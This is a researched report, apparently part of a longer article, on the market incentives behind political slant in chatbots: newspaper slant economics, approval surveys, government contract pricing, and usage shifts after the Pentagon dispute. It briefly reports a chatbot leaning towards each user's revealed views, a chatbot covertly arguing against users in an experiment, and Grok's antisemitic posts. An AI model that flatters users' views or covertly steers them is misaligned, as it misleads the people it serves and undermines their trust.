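Economists have studied a similar problem in newspapers. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the slant of 433 American dailies by comparing their wording with speeches in Congress. In 2005, for example, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that wrote "death tax" more often got a more Republican score.

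Gentzkow and Shapiro found that, within the same city, right-leaning newspapers sold better in more Republican zip codes and left-leaning newspapers sold better in more Democratic ones. They used this pattern to estimate which slant would earn each newspaper the most money. The average newspaper was already close to that slant, and moving one standard deviation away would have reduced its variable profit by about 18 per cent, although this estimate is imprecise.

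Readers' politics explained about 20 per cent of the variation in slant between newspapers, while ownership explained about 4 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newspapers might have shaped their readers' politics instead of following them, so Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the analysis using local church attendance, which predicts political views but which a newspaper is unlikely to change, and the relationship remained.

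### Which conditions hold for chatbots

If the same logic applied to chatbots, a company whose users resembled the whole country would do best near that country's political centre. One condition does seem to hold, since people in the Berkeley survey by Stray and colleagues approved most of answers that took their side. Other conditions don't:

- **Competition:** Gentzkow and Shapiro treated each newspaper as a local monopoly. Chatbot users can choose among several products, so a small company might do better by serving one political side than by competing with ChatGPT for everyone.
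- **Tailoring:** A newspaper prints the same stories for all its readers, but a chatbot can give each user a different answer.
- **Purpose:** People buy a newspaper to read the news, while most chatbot conversations are about something else. Slant should therefore affect chatbot sales less.
- **Geography:** A chatbot serves many countries at once, and the political centre differs between them.

The Berkeley survey's average approval scores give a rough idea of how much the first two differences could matter. The table combines them for two imaginary audiences.

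| What the chatbot does | Half conservative, half liberal | Nine in ten conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone a balanced answer | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Gives everyone a conservative answer | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gives each user an answer from their own side | 0.75 | 0.74 |

On these figures, a one-sided chatbot earns more approval than a balanced one only if at least 78 per cent of its users are on its side. A company with a mass audience therefore has good reason to prefer balance. But a chatbot that agrees with each user earns even more approval, so competition may reward what Timoneda found in GPT-5.5, which leaned towards whatever views the user had revealed. The calculation assumes that approval leads to use, and that users never compare the answers they get with anyone else's.

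Owners may also matter more for chatbots than for newspapers. A newspaper's owner has to work through many reporters and editors, whereas xAI changed Grok's answers across many subjects by editing a few lines of its prompt, in one case after Musk complained. Gentzkow and Shapiro caution that their average could hide owners' influence on topics in which they have a strong interest. For instance, newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from a 1996 telecommunications law covered it more favourably.

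### Selling neutrality and selling a stance

In November 2025, Anthropic published even-handedness scores for its own models and its rivals', with GPT-5 scoring lower than Claude and Llama 4 much lower. Anthropic had officials to persuade as well as customers. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology, and that Amodei complained of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims". But Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before Trump's order on "woke AI", so political pressure explains the decision to publicize the scores better than it explains the training.

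Published comparisons give developers with low scores a reason to improve, which is probably the most direct way that competition promotes neutrality. But they reward improvement only on what the test measures, and Anthropic's test doesn't measure accuracy.

xAI and Gab have instead sold a political stance, promoting Grok as "based" and Arya as conservative. Customers may not get what these companies advertise. Harrison reports that participants in the 2025 survey, Republicans and Democrats alike, saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. Arya, too, leaned left in the Washington Post's test.

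Grok still grew quickly. The data firm Apptopia estimated that its share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent in a year that included its antisemitic posts of July 2025 (Fortune, 2026). This is weak evidence of demand for a right-wing chatbot, because Gemini's share rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent over the same period without such a stance, and Grok has the advantage of being built into X. By October 2026, Moore ranked Claude as the clear third behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

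Hall sees some merit in a market of openly partisan chatbots, because no single company would then dictate values to everyone. But Hall also points out that people might choose a chatbot that tells them only what they already believe. Such a market would also do little for accuracy if partisan users preferred errors that fit their views.

### What government contracts are worth

The first federal deals brought in almost no money. In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Anthropic made a $1 offer the same month. xAI then charged $0.42, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) describes as a discount to OpenAI's price.

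The deals were worth far more as a way to win future customers. According to GSA, roughly 3.5 million federal employees have access to AI tools through such agreements. Once agencies depended on the tools, companies could charge for use, and OpenAI and Anthropic now do. GSA's *Buy SI*, a purchasing page updated in November 2026, lists the current prices.

| Developer | First price per agency | Current terms |
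|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50% discount on usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% discount on usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that its discount will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40 per cent of the full price, agencies would pay Anthropic about $1.5 billion over roughly 27 months, or $56 million a month. Agencies have no minimum spend, so the real figure could be much lower. By comparison, the data firm AppMagic estimated that Claude's mobile apps earned $97.2 million in July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The government is therefore a valuable customer, but Anthropic could probably survive without it.

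The lack of a minimum also gives the government another way to influence a chatbot's politics. An agency that dislikes the answers can use the product less, without having to prove a violation of the Unbiased AI Principles or end a contract. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this pressure.

Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) puts OpenAI's Pentagon contract at $200 million, far less than the billions Anthropic said the government's retaliation could cost it. But Anthropic's civilian government business recovered. The company signed its new GSA agreement a month after the appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations, and it reports that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using it.

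### Usage after the Pentagon dispute

Many ChatGPT users reacted within a day of OpenAI announcing its own Pentagon agreement. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the app data firm Sensor Tower, estimates that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday, February 28, 2026, compared with the day before. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store that day. On March 2, it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

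The 295 per cent rise in daily deletions makes ChatGPT's loss of users look larger than it was. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes the app each day, the rise brings that to about four in 10,000. By the end of that weekend, ChatGPT's daily US app users were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that began in January, claims 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI had just passed 50 million subscribers. OpenAI would have lost about 5 per cent of them if every signatory had been a subscriber and cancelled, but many signatories probably weren't paying.

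TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's leaders and to the company's government contracts. The campaign recommended alternatives including Claude and Gemini but advised against Grok, according to Euronews (2026). The boycott is therefore evidence that a company's donations and military work can drive some customers away, but not that a biased answer about abortion would. The closest evidence on bias comes from an experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which people became less willing to keep using a chatbot that covertly argued against their views.

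Claude's gains lasted much longer than the surge in uninstalls. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that monthly visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed between 947 and 969 million from May to August (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). The share of new users still visiting after six months rose from 25 to 45 per cent, which would be unlikely if most had joined only to make a point.

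The dispute can't account for all of this growth, because some of it came earlier. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* cites card data from about 28 million US consumers in which new subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February. Trump didn't issue his order until February 27, although the standoff was already in the news. EMARKETER also credits new products and viral marketing. Claude first entered the App Store's top ten on February 13, after Super Bowl advertisements mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. By February 22 it had dropped out of the top 20, so the advertisements seem to have caused a brief spike and the dispute a larger one. It is unknown how many of the people who stayed came because of the advertisements or the dispute.

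ChatGPT kept growing too. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that it reached 1 billion by June. Its market share fell, but that decline had started well before the boycott. Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market dropped from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026, according to the Korean outlet fnnews (2026).

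All these usage figures are estimates and can differ widely, so the direction of Claude's growth is much more certain than its size. Similarweb estimates that Claude's apps had 157 million monthly users in August, while Moore, using Sensor Tower's data, reports that ChatGPT has 14 times as many mobile users as Claude. For both to be right, ChatGPT's app would need about 2.2 billion monthly users.

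### Whether rivalry shortens testing

There is little evidence that competition has shortened political or safety testing, although a company that can lose a third of its market share in a year has an obvious reason to release models quickly. xAI launched Grok 4 on schedule a day after Grok's antisemitic posts, and Google released an image generator with a fault that a few historical prompts would probably have exposed. Haste or poor judgement could explain both decisions, and neither company has said that it cut a test short to keep up with a rival. Proving that competition was the cause would probably take internal schedules or testimony from staff.

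If companies do cut testing, they may be less tempted to skip political bias tests than to shorten slower work, such as having experts check answers for accuracy or probing a model's safety limits over long conversations. LLM graders already make bias tests quick, so skipping one would save little time, and a company that advertises its neutrality needs a score for each new model.
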